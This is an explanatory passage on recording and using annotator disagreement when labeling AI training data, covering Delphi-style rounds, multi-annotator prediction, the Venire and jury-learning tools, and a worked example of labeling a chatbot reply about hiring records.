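Annotators disagree on some items even when the rules are good. The easiest safeguard is to have them label each item and write a reason before they see anyone else's answer.

Annotators can exchange reasons without meeting. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts, participants answer a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and often asks people with unusual answers to explain them. Participants then answer again, repeating the process until their answers change little. Gene Rowe and George Wright concluded in a 1999 review that Delphi groups generally did better than ordinary discussion groups and than averages of people's first answers, but not consistently better than other structured procedures. Most of that evidence concerns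 forecasts and factual estimates, so it applies better to a question about drug doses than to one about offensiveness.

Anonymous rounds prevent a senior colleague's status from deciding the label, but they don't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. A labeling project could therefore circulate the reasons for each label without saying how many people chose it. It should also pass on the dissenter's own words rather than a summary.

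After the discussion, annotators label the item again in private and can declare it irresolvable, as in the crowd experiment on sarcasm described earlier. This option is useful only if pay doesn't depend on reaching agreement and the project has decided what to do with irresolvable items. The project might leave them out of training but keep them in a benchmark that accepts either answer.

Labels from before and after discussion, together with the annotators' reasons, help distinguish persuasion from giving in. Suppose five annotators start split three to two and end unanimous. If both dissenters cite a detail they had missed, discussion probably corrected a mistake. If neither can name a new reason, they may have just given in, and someone should review the item. If the split is still three to two after everyone has read every reason, an oversight is less likely to be the cause.

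### Predicting each annotator's label

Most projects can't ask five people about every item, let alone ask them twice. A multi-annotator model learns from the labels people have already given and predicts how each person would label a new item. The reward models described earlier that predict a spread of scores can show that people will disagree, but not which people will.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tests a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. The data are 27,665 social media posts, each labeled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. A language model first converts a post into a list of 768 numbers representing its content. For each annotator, a small separate layer then turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training adjusts an annotator's layer only on posts that person labeled,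 but it adjusts the shared language model on all of them. For a new post, the model produces 18 predicted votes, which the developer can count, weight or inspect.

The majority of the predicted votes matched the annotators' actual majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did. The scores were 59.5 and 57.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes, and they scored only 53.5 because each could learn from just one person's labels.

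The split among the predicted votes is also useful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured it as

(share voting "hate") × (share voting "not hate"),

which is at most 0.25. It averaged 0.049 when the model got the majority label right, about what a 17–1 vote gives, and 0.170 when it got the label wrong, about what a 14–4 vote gives. In one case, every annotator who saw a post declaring it acceptable to be a Nazi had called it hateful. Only 44% of the predicted votes agreed, so the model got it wrong. But such a close vote would have flagged the post for a person to check.

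In the more recent *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers keep people's separate ratings while training a chatbot, but don't model each person. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They then combined the ratings in different ways to train seven small and mid-sized language models, and used another AI model to score the trained models' answers for toxicity.

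| Ratings used in training | Average fall in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The raters never talked, so the last row does not measure the effect of discussion. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the model trained on unanimous ratings also had far less data. Comparing the average with the majority is more informative because both give one label per response, but three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority, so the majority version may have had fewer usable labels. Lower toxicity shows that a model became milder, which does not mean it represents dissenters better.

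### Sending the right cases to a panel

Predicted votes can also help a project decide which items to discuss. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a tool that does this for volunteer moderators on Reddit, who usually decide cases alone. In an earlier audit of one community, two moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. Venire predicts each moderator's decision from past decisions and recommends a panel when the team seems likely to split or to reject the first moderator's decision. Panel members can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves. Moderators can also add notes to each case, and the tool keeps a log of resolved cases, so a dissenter's reason can stay on record after the vote.

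Koshy and colleagues simulated this process with existing labels. One randomly chosen person decided each case unless it went to a panel, where a second person also voted and a third broke any tie. On a large toxicity dataset, sending just over 30% of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. When crowd workers applied a real community's rule against rudeness, getting that close required sending about 60%.

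These results came from choosing cases where the first decision conflicted with the predicted majority. This improves consistency efficiently, but the panel mostly reviews minority judgments that it will probably overturn. Choosing the cases most likely to divide people found more disagreements than choosing at random but did little for consistency, because the second person to judge a divisive case is almost as likely to hold the minority view as the majority one. A project that wants to learn from dissent should reserve some panels for divisive cases, even though they will do little to improve its consistency score.

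The predictions can also discourage discussion. When six moderators tried the tool, four treated a prediction that matched their own decision as a reason not to start a panel. Hiding the predictions until an annotator has voted would prevent some of this. Moderators also worried about extra work and about delay, since a post may be forgotten by the time a panel decides. Delay matters less for training data because no one is waiting to read it.

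### Choosing whose votes count

A multi-annotator model leaves open how to combine the predicted votes. In jury learning, the developer makes that choice explicitly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tested the method on 107,620 comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4:

1. The developer fills twelve seats with named annotators or with traits, such as six women and six men.
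2. The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit.
3. A model predicts each juror's rating from the text, that person's past ratings and the groups he or she belongs to.
4. The system averages the ratings within each jury and takes the middle result of the 100. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The model predicted ratings more accurately when it learned about individuals than when it used only their demographic groups. Its predictions differed from a person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for the version that used only groups and 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction.

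The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed 16 of the designs. On average, the share of nonwhite members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries changed 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard classifier. *The Consensus Trap* cites this figure as 14%.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with who was on the jury, because the researchers compared the jury model with a different kind of model, not with the same model using a jury that matched the original annotators. Annotators disagreed more often on the comments whose decisions changed (46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest), but decisions on borderline comments are also the most likely to change under any new model. The researchers also didn't ask the communities whether they preferred the new decisions.

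The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose one group's members would rate a comment 0.8 on average and another's 1.5. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.975, so the comment is labeled not toxic. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to 1.03 and changes the label to toxic, which shows a developer that the label depends on a single seat.

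A predicted juror can't take part in a discussion, where a real juror might explain that a word is a slur where she grew up, or change her mind after hearing such an explanation. A project could use the predictions to identify who is likely to object, then ask those people. Mitchell Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*, has since worked on CoVal and the conceptual multiverse, both of which deal with the reasons or choices behind votes.

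### Objections to modeling people

Many annotators label too few items for a model to learn their views. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* identifies this as a weakness of models that predict each annotator separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, their method beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. After they removed 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, though the differences were small. But removing a third of the annotators can also remove the minority judgments the method is meant to preserve.

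One reply is to have the model also learn from people with similar labels, as jury learning does for annotators who rated as few as 20 comments. But the model may rely on those people too much and predict a typical person's labels for someone unusual. A project should therefore check accuracy separately for people whose labels often differ from the majority, and collect more labels from them if the predictions are poor. Venire's smaller test suggests that this need not take many labels, since about 100 per person were enough to predict individual decisions with 73% accuracy.

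Privacy is harder to protect. Choosing a jury by sexual orientation requires recording each annotator's orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover such details or link them to other records. Pseudonyms help, but a long history of labels and reasons can still identify someone. A project can leave out demographics and rely on past labels, which predict fairly well how an individual will label, but then it can't choose a jury by group or check whether the model serves one group worse than another. Annotators should at least know what the project will store and be able to keep a personal reason out of a public release.

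Choosing jurors by group can also encourage stereotypes. Giving four seats to women for comments about women treats women as interchangeable. Jury learning reduces the problem by predicting each individual's judgment, drawing many different juries and showing how much members of a group differ. But the final decision still hides these differences, which can be large, as they were among the annotators who disagreed about slurs against their own communities.

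Whoever picks the jury has a great deal of power over the classifier. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company might blame a jury for decisions it wanted anyway. Ordinary majority voting doesn't avoid this problem, because its jury is whoever happened to label the data, and in this dataset that jury was 74% White. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries. These steps would expose a biased choice but not prevent one, so someone outside the developer also needs the authority to object.

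A developer can record dissent and still set firm rules for when a chatbot answers or refuses a request, so that users know what to expect. It can choose those rules separately from the labels. For example, a company might refuse requests for weapons advice if 20% of annotators see a serious danger but require a majority before refusing a crude joke. If it later changes either threshold, it can recalculate the decisions without collecting new labels. It couldn't do this if the file contained only a single "harmful" or "harmless" label for each request.

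### One item from start to finish

Suppose the chatbot gives a neutral reply to the manager who wants to avoid hiring women. It warns that rejecting people for their sex is illegal, then advises keeping written reasons for every rejection in case of a lawsuit. Under the developer's policy, replies must not help users break discrimination law.

Five annotators each label the reply on their own. Three choose "harmless" because the reply warns about the law and because record-keeping is standard advice. The fourth, who used to investigate employment complaints, chooses "harmful" because employers use made-up written reasons to hide discrimination. The fifth chooses "harmful" because the reply never objects to the manager's sexism.

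Everyone then reads the five reasons without names or a count, and labels the reply again in private. Two of the three who chose "harmless" switch, both citing the investigator's point. The project records the following:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| First labels | 2 harmful, 3 harmless |
| Second labels | 4 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Reason for the changes | Written reasons can hide discrimination |
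| Decision | Harmful, by majority of the second labels |
| Dissent | Honest managers need the same advice, and any employment lawyer would give it |
| Unsettled point | Should the reply object to sexism or stay neutral? |
| Guidelines | Version in force, and any rule that this item changed |

The developer is applying its own policy here, so it trains on "harmful". If it wanted to estimate public opinion, it would start from the first labels.

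The team uses the dissent straight away. It writes a rule that a reply should not offer advice on documenting rejections to someone who has stated a discriminatory aim. It then adds a test case in which a manager with no such aim asks how to keep hiring records, and labels the same advice harmless. Without that case, a model might learn to treat all advice about hiring records as harmful.

A simple vote count would not have recorded the point about sexism, because the annotator who raised it ended up voting with the majority. The point goes to the people who write the guidelines, along with similar comments on other items.

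This process can be quick. In the Cicero experiments, workers took about 14 seconds to read a counterargument and reconsider. At that rate, five people reading four reasons each would need less than five minutes of paid time in total, plus the time to write their reasons. A ten-minute meeting of the same five people would take 50 minutes of paid time.
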